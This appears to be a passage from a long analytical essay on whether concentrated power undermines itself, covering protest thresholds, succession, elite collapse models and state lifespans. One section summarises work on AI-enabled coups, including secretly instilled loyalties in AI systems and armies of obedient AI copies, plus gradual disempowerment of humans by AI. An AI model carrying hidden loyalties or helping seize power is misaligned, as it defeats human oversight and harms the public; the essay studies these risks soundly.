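The right-hand side is the person's threshold. With a = b = 1 and c = 0.8, a committed opponent (x = 1) joins once 10% of people are protesting, and a milder one (x = 0.75) joins at 30%. But if the government treats committed opponents more harshly, so that b = 2 for them, their threshold rises to 40% and the milder opponents join before them. Something like this may have happened in Egypt in 2011, where moderates began the protests and the Muslim Brotherhood, a much fiercer opponent of the regime, held back at first.

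Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots, in which each person is less likely to be caught as the crowd grows. A few people's thresholds can affect whether everybody else joins. Suppose the ten members of a society each join a protest once the share already protesting reaches 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, respectively. The first person protests alone, which brings the share to 10%, and the protest stops there because everybody else needs at least 20%.

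Now suppose a policeman insults the second person, whose threshold falls from 20% to 10%. That person joins, which brings the protest to 20%. The third person then joins, which brings it to 30%, and the others follow one by one until 90% of the population is protesting. The last person, whose threshold is 100%, stays at home because the protest can't reach 100% without them.

Measuring the general level of anger wouldn't have revealed the danger. The insult lowered the average threshold only from 47% to 46%. If it had instead lowered the last person's threshold from 100% to 50%, the protest would still have stopped at 10%. A protest would also stop at 10% in a much angrier society where one person has a threshold of zero and the other nine have thresholds of 20%. The average threshold there is only 18%, but nobody will join a lone protester. To predict a revolution, the secret police would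 need to know everyone's threshold quite precisely, and people may not know their own.

This also makes the theory hard to test, because whether a hated government survives or falls, one can attribute the outcome to how the thresholds were distributed. Kuran's model convincingly explains why good observers fail to see revolutions coming, but it can't by itself show that every quiet dictatorship is close to one.

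### Eastern Europe in 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in quick succession. In These Times' *Reagan and Gorbachev Didn't Tear Down the Berlin Wall* describes large marches in Hungary in the spring of 1989, Solidarity's election victory in Poland that summer, and the revolt in East Germany that autumn. Students in Prague began demonstrating little more than a week after the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia ended by the end of the month. Each success would have lowered the threshold for protest elsewhere by showing people that it could work.

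The Monday demonstrations in the East German city of Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces had prepared to use violence but held back. The crowds were much larger in the following weeks, as people who had stayed at home for fear of being shot had learned that they probably wouldn't be.

The restraint of the security forces may matter more than any hidden shift in opinion. East Europeans had protested before, and soldiers had crushed them in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not send troops to save allied governments. In the model, this reduced b, the benefit of siding with the government, for nearly everyone at once. Kuran's theory explains the speed of the collapse well, but the trigger was a large change in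 the means of enforcement, not a small event.

Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in Timișoara, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Soldiers arrested him within three days, and after a brief trial they executed him and his wife.

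Soldiers presumably have thresholds too. A conscript who alone refuses to fire may face a firing squad, but he is fairly safe if his whole regiment refuses with him. A ruler can therefore lose an army that seemed loyal the day before, with no more warning than he gets from the crowd.

Kuran argues that after a government suddenly collapses, the revolutionary leaders who replace it repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, because they have just seen how fast support can vanish. This may be one reason why revolutions against concentrated power so often lead to more concentrated power.

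### Choosing an heir

A ruler's death gives his supporters another occasion to desert him, and they may start planning for it years ahead. A king with no heir can't promise his nobles that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies. If he names an heir, he creates a rival who will gain the throne when he dies. In medieval and early modern Europe, a monarch's death often led to civil or foreign war, which made ordinary people suffer too, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes.

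The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, could solve both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this with data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by nobles choosing among members of a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the throne passes to the ruler's brothers before his sons.

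| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share who lost the throne to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Dividing the share of kings who lost the throne by the average reign gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed of about 1 in 135 under primogeniture, 1 in 25 under election and 1 in 16 under agnatic seniority. Brothers seem to have been especially dangerous heirs because they were close to the king in age and might never rule if they waited for him to die naturally.

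Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within each of the 12 states that changed their rule of succession. After they adjusted for other influences, such as foreign threats and whether rivals had deposed the previous monarch, the risk of deposition was still about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Lasting differences between states therefore can't explain the result, though kings' positions may have improved for some other reason at about the time the rule changed.

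Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, but later they deposed fewer. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, ten survived to 1800, and only one of the others fell to conquest. All 11 states that never adopted it lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Geography may explain part of this contrast, since six of those nine, including Serbia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of the expanding Ottoman Empire.

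Kokkonen and Sundell found a similar pattern in nine modern absolute monarchies. In the three with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco), no ruler who took the throne after 1900 had been deposed, while at least one had been deposed in each of the other six. The sample includes only 44 monarchs, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that primogeniture in 27 European monarchies was also associated with fewer civil wars at succession and with longer dynasties. In their study of these monarchies, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that a large family generally protected a monarch, because relatives helped to deter challengers from outside the family. So the danger of having heirs nearby depended on what they stood to gain.

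A simple rule of inheritance therefore seems to have removed much of the danger of depending on one mortal man, without giving his subjects any power. That supports the view that institutional design matters more than how concentrated power is, and gives some support to the view that concentrated control can last. Other institutions can do a similar job without a crown prince being named in the ruler's lifetime, as Iran's Assembly of Experts did after Khamenei's death.

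### Sharing power with the elite

A ruler might also make himself safer by giving powerful people less reason to rebel. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that Christian kings in Western Europe and Muslim sultans reigned for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that the kings later reigned much longer. They attribute this difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on local lords for soldiers, so they had to bargain with those lords and accept limits on royal power. Sultans used mamluks, slave soldiers imported from non-Muslim lands, so they had less need to bargain with local elites.

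A ruler who replaces the people he has to bargain with may come to depend on their replacements. Importing soldiers with no local ties did not guarantee their loyalty, because they were still armed men with interests of their own. Mamluks, who were soldiers imported in this way, ruled Egypt themselves from 1250 to 1517.

Sharing power may not have made European rulers safer. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared states with one another, monarchs with a parliament faced about half the risk of being deposed. When they compared each state with its own past, that difference disappeared, while the benefit of primogeniture remained. Parliaments aren't the same as the feudal limits that Blaydes and Chaney have in mind, but this result is a reason for caution. In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) also disputes the belief that European rulers were exceptionally stable, using data on more than 1,000 monarchs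 in Europe and China.

### Safe emperors and a weak state

Chinese emperors protected themselves in a different way, by keeping the elite divided. Wang (2022) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* that they faced a "sovereign's dilemma", because an elite united enough to strengthen the state was also united enough to overthrow the ruler.

Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), a few hundred noble families who married among themselves linked the capital to the provinces. They shared power with the emperor, and China was the world's dominant empire. But in the late Tang period, the chance that the elite would depose an emperor rose to almost 50%.

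A rebellion in the late ninth century destroyed this aristocracy. The emperors of the Song dynasty, which began in 960, recruited officials from across the country through competitive examinations. These officials had their family ties in scattered localities, which made it harder for them to act together. The emperors also encouraged divisions among them. When one emperor promoted reformers to strengthen the army and the treasury, a minister advised him to keep their opponents in office too, so that "no one will dare to do wrong". The emperor did so, which secured his position but sabotaged the reforms. The dynasty later lost northern China to invaders.

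Chinese emperors became much safer from the Song dynasty onwards, and by the eighteenth century their average reign was almost 20 years. Meanwhile, taxes fell from more than 15% of the economy in the early Song period to about 1% under the Qing, the last dynasty.

An emperor might divide his elite to protect himself even if this puts his dynasty at greater risk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that with a united elite he faces a 3% yearly risk of a coup and a 0.2% yearly risk that invaders or rebels destroy the dynasty. Dividing the elite cuts the first risk to 0.5% but raises the second to 0.7%, so his own total risk falls from 3.2% to 1.2% a year. But if coups only replace him with a relative, only invaders or rebels can end the dynasty, and its expected life falls from 500 years to about 143.

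Wang believes that this weakness, rather than the Opium Wars or the Taiping Rebellion, brought down imperial China in the early twentieth century. This history supports the claim that power undermines itself well, because the weakness came from the methods that kept emperors in power. But the collapse took a very long time to come, and the Qing dynasty alone lasted from 1644 to 1911. Its low taxes also may not be wholly a sign of weakness. A government with no equal nearby may need less money for war, and the Kangxi Emperor chose to freeze the quotas for one of the main taxes in 1712.

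The dilemma also depends on the ruler having enemies. A weak state endangers its ruler when somebody can invade it or when it cannot stop a rebellion. A ruler with no foreign rivals would face only the second danger, and he could avoid the dilemma altogether if his officials worked well together but would never combine against him.

### Machines that watch and machines that obey

Governments already use AI to make protest riskier. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of Chinese government purchases with data on local unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. They used the weather to test whether the purchases caused the reduction, since people are less likely to gather in the rain. When the weather was good for protesting, places that had bought more of the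 technology had less unrest than places that had bought less.

In Kuran's model, a camera that can identify protesters raises the threshold for joining, especially for the few who would otherwise go first. It doesn't change what people privately think, so a larger revolt could still follow if they came to believe the police had stopped acting on the pictures. Cameras help the police find people, but officers still have to arrest them. The evidence from China concerns ordinary local protest, so we can't tell from it whether facial recognition would save a government whose own forces had deserted it.

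*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems replaced military officers. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. AI systems in the troops' place might have obeyed the hardliners.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could come to control such machines. A head of state or of an AI company might openly have AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone might secretly make the systems loyal to them, and that loyalty could remain when the army or the government began to use the systems. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

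Using copies of one AI system would also remove the protection that comes from many people deciding separately whether to obey. Suppose a massacre needs ten commanders, each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to prevent it. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If ten copies of one AI system replace the commanders and all make the same choice, the chance falls to 20%. If the copies did refuse, though, the ruler would lose his whole force at once.

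A ruler with an army of machines would still depend on the people who build the systems, update them and control who may give them orders. These people could have the same hold over him that generals have now. If an engineer can redirect an army by changing its software, a coup may need only one traitor instead of a regiment. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts inspect them for hidden loyalties. A ruler who wants an army that will obey any order has reason to resist such training, but he needs something like the inspections for his own safety. If an insider still manages to take over the machines, the new ruler gets the same obedient army.

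## Whether rulers exhaust the people and resources they depend on

A ruler whose army always obeys him can still fall if he runs out of food or money to supply it. Luke Kemp thinks elites often ruin themselves by taking more from their societies than they can replace. Mathematical models help show which assumptions this conclusion needs. One is that elites can't live without ordinary people's work, and advanced AI might make that false.

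### Elites and commoners

*Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) adapts a standard model of wolves and rabbits. Wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful and starve when they have eaten too many, which lets the rabbits recover. In HANDY, people replace the wolves and natural resources replace the rabbits. People can also store a surplus, and they are divided into commoners, who produce everything, and elites, who control the store and take larger rations from it.

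| Quantity | Change per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners, x_C | (β − α_C)x_C | births minus deaths |
| Elites, x_E | (β − α_E)x_E | births minus deaths |
| Nature, y | γy(λ − y) − δx_C y | regrowth minus harvest |
| Stored wealth, w | δx_C y − msx_C − mκsx_E | harvest minus what each class consumes |

Nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ, and each commoner uses it up at rate δ. When the store is full, m is 1, so a commoner consumes the subsistence amount s and an elite consumes κ times as much. When the store runs low, m falls and everyone's consumption shrinks in the same proportion.

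In the standard runs, annual births in each class equal 3% of its members. Annual deaths equal 1% if people get at least the subsistence amount and rise towards 7% as their rations approach zero. The number of commoners stops growing when m falls to two thirds, because deaths are then 1% + ⅓ × 6%, or 3%. If κ is 100, each elite still gets 67 times the subsistence amount at that point, so the elite class keeps growing by 2% a year.

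Motesharrei and colleagues varied inequality and the rate at which commoners use up nature. The "best rate" below is the rate that supports the largest population in a society without elites. The two population figures follow from their formulas and standard settings.

| Elites | Use of nature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Best rate | Steady population of 75,000 |
| None | 2.5 times the best rate | Ups and downs, then a steady 48,000 |
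| None | 4 times | Repeated booms and collapses |
| None | 5.5 times | Everyone dies and nature is gone |
| Consume 100 times as much as commoners | Best rate | Everyone dies, but nature recovers |
| Consume 100 times as much as commoners | 15 times | Everyone dies, faster, and nature is gone |

Inequality alone causes the collapse in the fifth row, because the same society would have lasted without elites. The run starts with an elite of 0.001 people, and nothing seems wrong for about 500 years. The elite grows 2% a year, so by then it has about 20 members, who consume as much as 2,000 commoners. After 700 years it would have about 1,000 members consuming as much as 100,000 commoners, more than the land can feed. The commoners starve, the harvest fails, and then the elites starve too.

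Motesharrei and colleagues argue that the elites can carry on as usual while disaster approaches because they suffer much later than the commoners. The elites can also point to centuries of apparent success as a reason not to reform. This could explain why even a ruler who cares only about himself might act too late.

### What produces the collapse

Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, proved that the HANDY model always ends in collapse if the elite class grows at least as fast as the commoners at all times. The main idea is that whenever the number of commoners is steady, the better-fed elites are still multiplying, so the society can't reach a balance.

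If both classes have the same birth rates and respond to hunger in the same way, the proof applies to any degree of inequality. A society whose elites ate just 1% more than its commoners would eventually die out. That is hard to believe because unequal societies have existed for thousands of years, so the model must be missing something important.

The original model does not allow elites to lose their status. Akhavan and Yorke added a term that turns some elites into commoners every year, and found that the society could then reach a stable balance. They suggest that primogeniture has limited the size of real elites, since only one son inherits the family's wealth. Motesharrei and colleagues also found a stable society in which elites consumed ten times as much as commoners, but only when they set the birth rate at 2% for elites and 6.5% for commoners. The danger therefore comes from an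 elite that grows without limit, and a small ruling group could avoid it by keeping its numbers down.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter severely criticised the HANDY model in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He said there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any ancient society to collapse, and that a modeller who chooses the right assumptions can get any result. He also pointed out that societies without hierarchies have collapsed. This objection is weaker than the others, because HANDY includes collapses in societies without elites.

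Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for thought experiments and didn't fit it to any society's history. They compare the collapse that inequality causes in the model to that of the Maya, whose population never recovered although nature did, but this resemblance can't show that elite consumption caused the Maya collapse. Later work hasn't necessarily tested that claim either. For example, *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations* (2024) adds shocks to the model but leaves out the elites.

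The HANDY model describes one way rulers could destroy themselves, but it provides little evidence about how often they do. It also leaves out revolts and coups, which could remove a real ruler long before the ruling elite went hungry.

### Too many would-be leaders

Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory, which Kemp partly adopts, concerns revolt rather than starvation. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) attributes instability to falling living standards for ordinary people, competition within the elite, and a weakening state.

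Competition within the elite can rise much faster than the number of candidates. If the number of people competing for ten high offices doubles from 12 to 24, the number who miss out rises sevenfold, from two to 14. Some of those who miss out have the education and connections to organise a revolt. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. NASW's *A perfect storm* describes Turchin's modern version of this danger, in which an economy produces more graduates than suitable jobs.

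Turchin combines the three pressures in an index called the Political Stress Indicator. The measure of popular distress rises when wages lag behind the economy and when more people are young and live in cities. The elite measure rises when more elites compete for income and office, and the state measure rises with public debt and distrust of the government. He multiplies the three measures, so if each doubles, the index rises eightfold. If one is close to zero, the index stays low even if the other two are high. A ruler may therefore be able to stay safe by controlling only one of the pressures, for instance by creating enough well-paid offices for ambitious people.

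In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States and Western Europe would grow over the following decade. When he and Korotayev checked the forecast, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. According to Fortune (2024), Turchin believes that violence breaks out about every 50 years, once elites have forgotten what happened last time, and that a new period of unrest began in 2020.

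Turchin published the forecast in advance, which is unusual for a theory of history, and Turchin (2020) released the data and code so that others could check the work. But a forecast that unrest will rise has a fairly good chance of coming true by luck. If unrest is as likely to rise as to fall in any decade, a guess would be right half the time. Success in several countries is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 2008 financial crisis and the spread of social media affected all of them. The United States has existed for only about five of the supposed 50-year cycles, which is very few for establishing a pattern.

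Riots are also much less severe than the collapse of a state. The American, British and other Western European states have so far survived the unrest, and elected leaders have continued to replace one another. The forecast gives some support to the claim that these pressures cause unrest, but much less to the claim that they bring down those in power.

### The cost of solving problems

Tainter gives his own explanation of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by creating new offices, building canals or training specialists. The easiest and most useful solutions usually come first. Later ones take more resources and achieve less, until a society uses most of its surplus to maintain what it already has and has too little left to respond to a new crisis.

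Suppose a kingdom hires officials in groups of ten, and each group costs 10 tons of grain a year. The first group organises irrigation and adds 100 tons to the harvest. The second adds 30 by building roads, the third adds 10 by keeping records, and the fourth adds 5 by checking those records. The 40 officials together still add much more grain than they cost, but the last ten add 5 tons less than they cost. If the kingdom keeps hiring officials like these, its yearly surplus will shrink even if the harvests stay good.

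Tainter applied this idea to Rome, and both he and Kemp argue that conquest brought the empire diminishing returns. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy, and paid for them by debasing the coinage and raising taxes. Some peasants abandoned their land. By the end, people in many provinces had little to gain from defending the empire. Kemp blames elites who kept taking more, whereas Tainter would expect similar trouble even under honest, modest emperors.

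Tainter's theory that societies collapse when added complexity brings diminishing returns competes with the claim that domination causes collapse, because a republic of equal farmers could also build too many canals and create too much administration. Rising taxes and falling returns don't by themselves favour either theory, since greedy rulers and expensive solutions to shared problems would both produce them. Separating the theories would require comparing societies that were similarly complex but differed in how much their elites took.

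A strong ruler might cope with Tainter's problem of rising costs better or worse than a republic. He may be unable to dismiss officials who keep him in power, but he may be able to force through cuts that an assembly would block. The Byzantine Empire lost much of its territory in the seventh century but survived with a simpler army and administration, so rising costs needn't end in collapse.

Tainter also warns that explanations of collapse go in and out of fashion with the issues of the day. In Discover, he noted that scholars blamed class conflict during the Cold War, then climate change, and then inequality once "the 1%" became a public topic. This is a good reason to be careful with any current theory, including one that blames too much complexity, but a fashionable explanation can still be true.

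### Rulers who no longer need workers

In the HANDY model, elites die out because they depend on food that commoners produce. Akhavan and Yorke state this dependence as a separate assumption and point out that the result fails without it. If elites had an unlimited source of food from elsewhere, the commoners could die out while the elite population kept growing.

Advanced AI and robots could be such a source. Suppose 75,000 machines did the harvesting in HANDY, each as productive as a commoner and needing no food. With the standard settings, they would harvest as much as nature can regrow. That would be enough for 500 elites to consume 100 times the subsistence amount forever, even if every commoner had died. To keep consuming that much, the elites would still have to limit their numbers. If they kept multiplying, their population would reach 75,000 and they would live as poorly as the commoners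 once did, but they would not die out.

Two works from 2025 argue that something like this could happen to real societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, a point Dean also makes, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore largely accept that concentrated power undermined itself in the past, but they think AI could remove this limit.

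In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about money. Suppose a government spends $3,000 a year on a person's schooling and health, and this raises the tax that person pays from $1,000 to $5,000. The government gains $1,000 after costs, so even a selfish ruler will want to build schools. If machines later do all the work and the person pays no tax with or without the spending, the same $3,000 earns the government nothing.

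Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals often neglect their people because the money comes from the ground. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

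Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, kept it despite neglecting his people. He outlasted Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who ruled until he died in 2020. Two countries can't establish a general rule, but they show that a ruler can neglect his people for decades if his income doesn't depend on them. Rulers can do this without AI, but AI could make it possible in far more countries.

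Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler who could stop a revolt with surveillance and armed drones. A ruler who made concessions out of fear could also withdraw them once he felt safe. Drago and Laine see more hope in institutions like Norway's. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

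Companies could still find customers if most people became poor. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, but most people can spend mainly because they earn wages. If the wages went to the owners of machines instead, companies could sell to those owners and to one another. They might build data centres, weapons or rockets instead of family cars. That would ruin a company that sells family cars, but not necessarily whoever is in control.

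A ruler with AI need not neglect people, but neglecting them would no longer weaken him. Drago and Laine expect competition to push states towards neglect, because a state that taxes its AI companies to support the public may fall behind its rivals. A ruler without rivals wouldn't face that pressure and might be able to feed everyone at very little cost. But his people would be poorly protected, because whether he fed them would depend on what he wanted.

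Even generous payments could leave people without power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it no longer depends on its citizens for money, while they depend on it. They also think human leaders may come to rely on AI systems to write laws and advise them on which to pass. If so, a ruler might gradually lose control to these systems while the economy continued to grow. In a sense, his power would have undermined itself without exhausting people or resources and without a collapse.

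### Chips, electricity and the years of transition

A ruler who replaces workers with machines still depends on chips, electricity and raw materials, which other people may control. Drago and Laine expect the companies that supply these to remain valuable after most workers have lost their bargaining power. For example, the most advanced chips require machines made only by ASML, a company in the Netherlands, so a ruler who doesn't control the Netherlands could lose access to those machines.

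This dependence gives a few suppliers power over the ruler, but it may do little for everyone else. Farmers and soldiers made up a large part of the population, so a ruler who depended on them had some reason to keep many people alive and fairly content. A ruler who depends on a chip factory could keep its staff content with a much smaller payment, and he might not need staff at all if machines ran the factory. A monopoly supplier might also replace the ruler, leaving power as concentrated as before.

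Chips also wear out one by one, while an army can desert overnight. If a tenth of a ruler's working chips failed every year and he could buy no more, he would still have half of them after six and a half years. That might be enough time to build a factory or conquer a supplier. Losing electricity would be more urgent, since most machines would soon stop. Such a ruler may therefore be in more danger from a sudden interruption than from gradual exhaustion, though he could still run out of some materials. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) extends HANDY to resources that don't grow back.

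People will also remain necessary for some time. Oil states still need workers to extract oil and move it to the ports, and AI companies need people to build power stations and repair cables. Drago and Laine expect robots to develop more slowly than AI that works on a computer, so manual workers may keep some bargaining power after office workers have lost theirs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled for decades, rulers would still need people during that time.

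A ruler who misjudges when machines can replace people could exhaust a workforce he still needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and companies will stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to replace soon. Suppose a country stops training electricians because it expects robots to do the work in ten years, but the robots take thirty. If a thirtieth of its current electricians retire every year, a third will have gone after ten years and two thirds after twenty, while its data centres need more wiring than ever.

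Companies could make the same mistake. Drago and Laine expect many of them to stop hiring junior staff first, because AI can do the simplest tasks and managers would rather not dismiss people they already employ. But companies also get their future managers from their junior staff. If AI could replace the juniors but not the managers, a company would save money for several years and then have nobody who had learned how to run it.

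## How long concentrated power has lasted, and what replaced it

If rulers tend to exhaust their workers, lose their officers or act on false reports, their states should end sooner. Historians can date several hundred states well enough to measure how long they lasted, but they know much less about how concentrated power was in each one. Lifespans alone are therefore only a weak test of the view that concentrated power undermines itself.

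### Whether states weaken with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to find how the risk of death changes with age.

The researchers found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first 200 years and then stayed about level. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Because the risk for states stops rising, some last for millennia. Curry (2024), in *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, reports that Seshat, a second database covering 291 societies, gave similar results. This is only a partial check, because the first database drew some of its entries from Seshat.

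Scheffer and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, several reasons why older states might be more vulnerable, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract too much from the population. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, argues that a drought or other catastrophe is often just a trigger, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. His colleague Tim Lenton says in a University of Exeter statement that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

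One sign of declining resilience is that a system takes longer to recover from each shock. Curry describes the Pueblo farmers of what is now the southwestern United States, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, an average of about 195 years apart. Each recovery was slower than the one before. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from only four crises in one region.

Even if states do age, domination may not be the reason, because Tainter's theory of rising costs and Kemp's theory of extraction would both predict this pattern.

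Young states may also look safer than they were, because a state that fell apart after five years may have left too few records to be counted.

The levelling-off is hard to interpret too, because the average risk falls as the most fragile states disappear. Suppose 100 fragile states each have a 2% risk of ending every year, and 100 sturdy ones each have a 0.2% risk. The average risk starts at 1.1%. After a century, about 13 fragile states and 82 sturdy ones remain, and the average risk is about 0.45%, although no individual state has become safer. Real states might therefore go on weakening after their second century while the average stays level.

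Arbesman had earlier concluded, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), that an empire's risk of collapse didn't depend on its age. He used data on 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

A study of only 41 empires could easily have missed a moderate change in risk. If the risk was constant and the average life was 220 years, about eight of the 41 should have ended within 50 years. If the risk was half as high during the first 50 years, about four should have. Chance alone can often produce a difference that small. Among 324 states, the expected numbers would be about 66 and 35, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

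A larger study nevertheless supports Arbesman's conclusion. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) examined 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, but half had ended within 210 years, almost exactly as expected if the risk of ending were constant. A statistical test showed no significant departure from constant risk. But Ciliberti took the average from the same data he tested, which makes the test more lenient, and he acknowledges that passing it doesn't prove the risk was constant.

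Premodern states on average either stayed equally vulnerable over time or became more so, whereas a regime that makes itself secure in stages would become safer. Some modern states seem to follow a different pattern. In *Cliophysics*, a study of African countries, the risk of regime change was often high at first, then steady, and then high again.

Individual rulers lasted much less time than states. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, and half ended within ten years. That implies a risk of about 7% each year that a reign would end, so a 300-year dynasty would typically have had about twenty emperors. Haywood concludes that the same pattern held for over two thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's evidence that emperors became much safer from the Song dynasty on.

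### What counts as an ending

The study of 324 states used data from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which covers more than 440 states and gives the dates that experts commonly accept for the beginning and end of each. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them.

Those experts don't all mean the same thing by an end. In some cases the government, economy and society all collapsed, while in others a general replaced the emperor and founded a new dynasty. Kemp counts Rome's change from a republic to an empire as an ending, although power became more concentrated and the Roman state survived. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, offers a stricter definition, under which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

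These choices can greatly affect the average. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one state that lasted over a thousand years, but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Kemp left out 30 states because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. The 30 include Elam and the Venetian Empire, while Ciliberti lists Elam and the Republic of Venice among his five longest-lived empires.

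The cause of each ending matters even more for the view that concentrated power undermines itself. Suppose states have a 1 in 300 risk of ending each year, but only one ending in five results from the way the rulers held power. The yearly risk that rulers bring on themselves is then 1 in 1,500. Kemp hopes to record causes in future versions, but the lifespans he has published so far don't show whether a state ended because of how it was ruled or because it had a stronger neighbour.

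Ciliberti tracked how empires' territory changed, using the number of modern countries each empire covered as a rough measure of its size. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then stayed large until they ended. Longer-lasting ones shrank noticeably over the last fifth of their existence. He infers from these patterns that a rare outside shock, such as an invasion or a climate crisis, was the most likely cause of collapse.

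That inference is weak, because a coup or revolution can also destroy a large empire suddenly. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits the territory of many empires to a single curve of rise, peak and decline, which suggests a more gradual end. But territory is a poor guide to internal strength, because an empire may keep its borders for decades while its treasury empties.

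### Large empires

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp gives the average lifespan of a state as 326 years, and that of the largest states as 155 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, about 0.31% of all states and 0.65% of the largest would end each year.

The largest states seem to have been shorter-lived than smaller ones. MOROS includes 59 "mega-empires" that ruled more than a million square kilometres. If the average of 155 years was calculated from these, chance would probably account for only about 40 years in either direction. The shorter lifespan is surprising because conquering a huge territory takes time, and a state that dies young may never become large.

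It is much less clear that concentrated power was the reason. A large empire has long borders to defend, and a governor on the frontier may wait weeks for an answer from the capital. Many large empires also ruled through local princes who kept their own soldiers, so power in them may have been less concentrated than in a small kingdom whose king could visit every landowner in a month. To separate the effect of size from that of concentrated power, one would have to compare states of similar size that shared power to different degrees.

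*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* suggests that a state's size could also affect how it ends. It simulates the history of Europe, Asia and Africa. In the simulation, states could conquer one another or collapse from within once they had more would-be elites than positions for them, a mechanism close to Turchin's theory. Neighbours annexed about 70% of the simulated states, and internal crises ended the other 30%. But all of the largest empires ended in internal crisis, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

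In the simulation, new states in thinly populated farmland lasted about 500 years before such a crisis. The states that formed afterwards lasted only about 200 years because they began with more people and reached their limits sooner. The simulation can't show that real empires fell this way, because its rules make overcrowded elites cause collapse.

### Shared power and natural disasters

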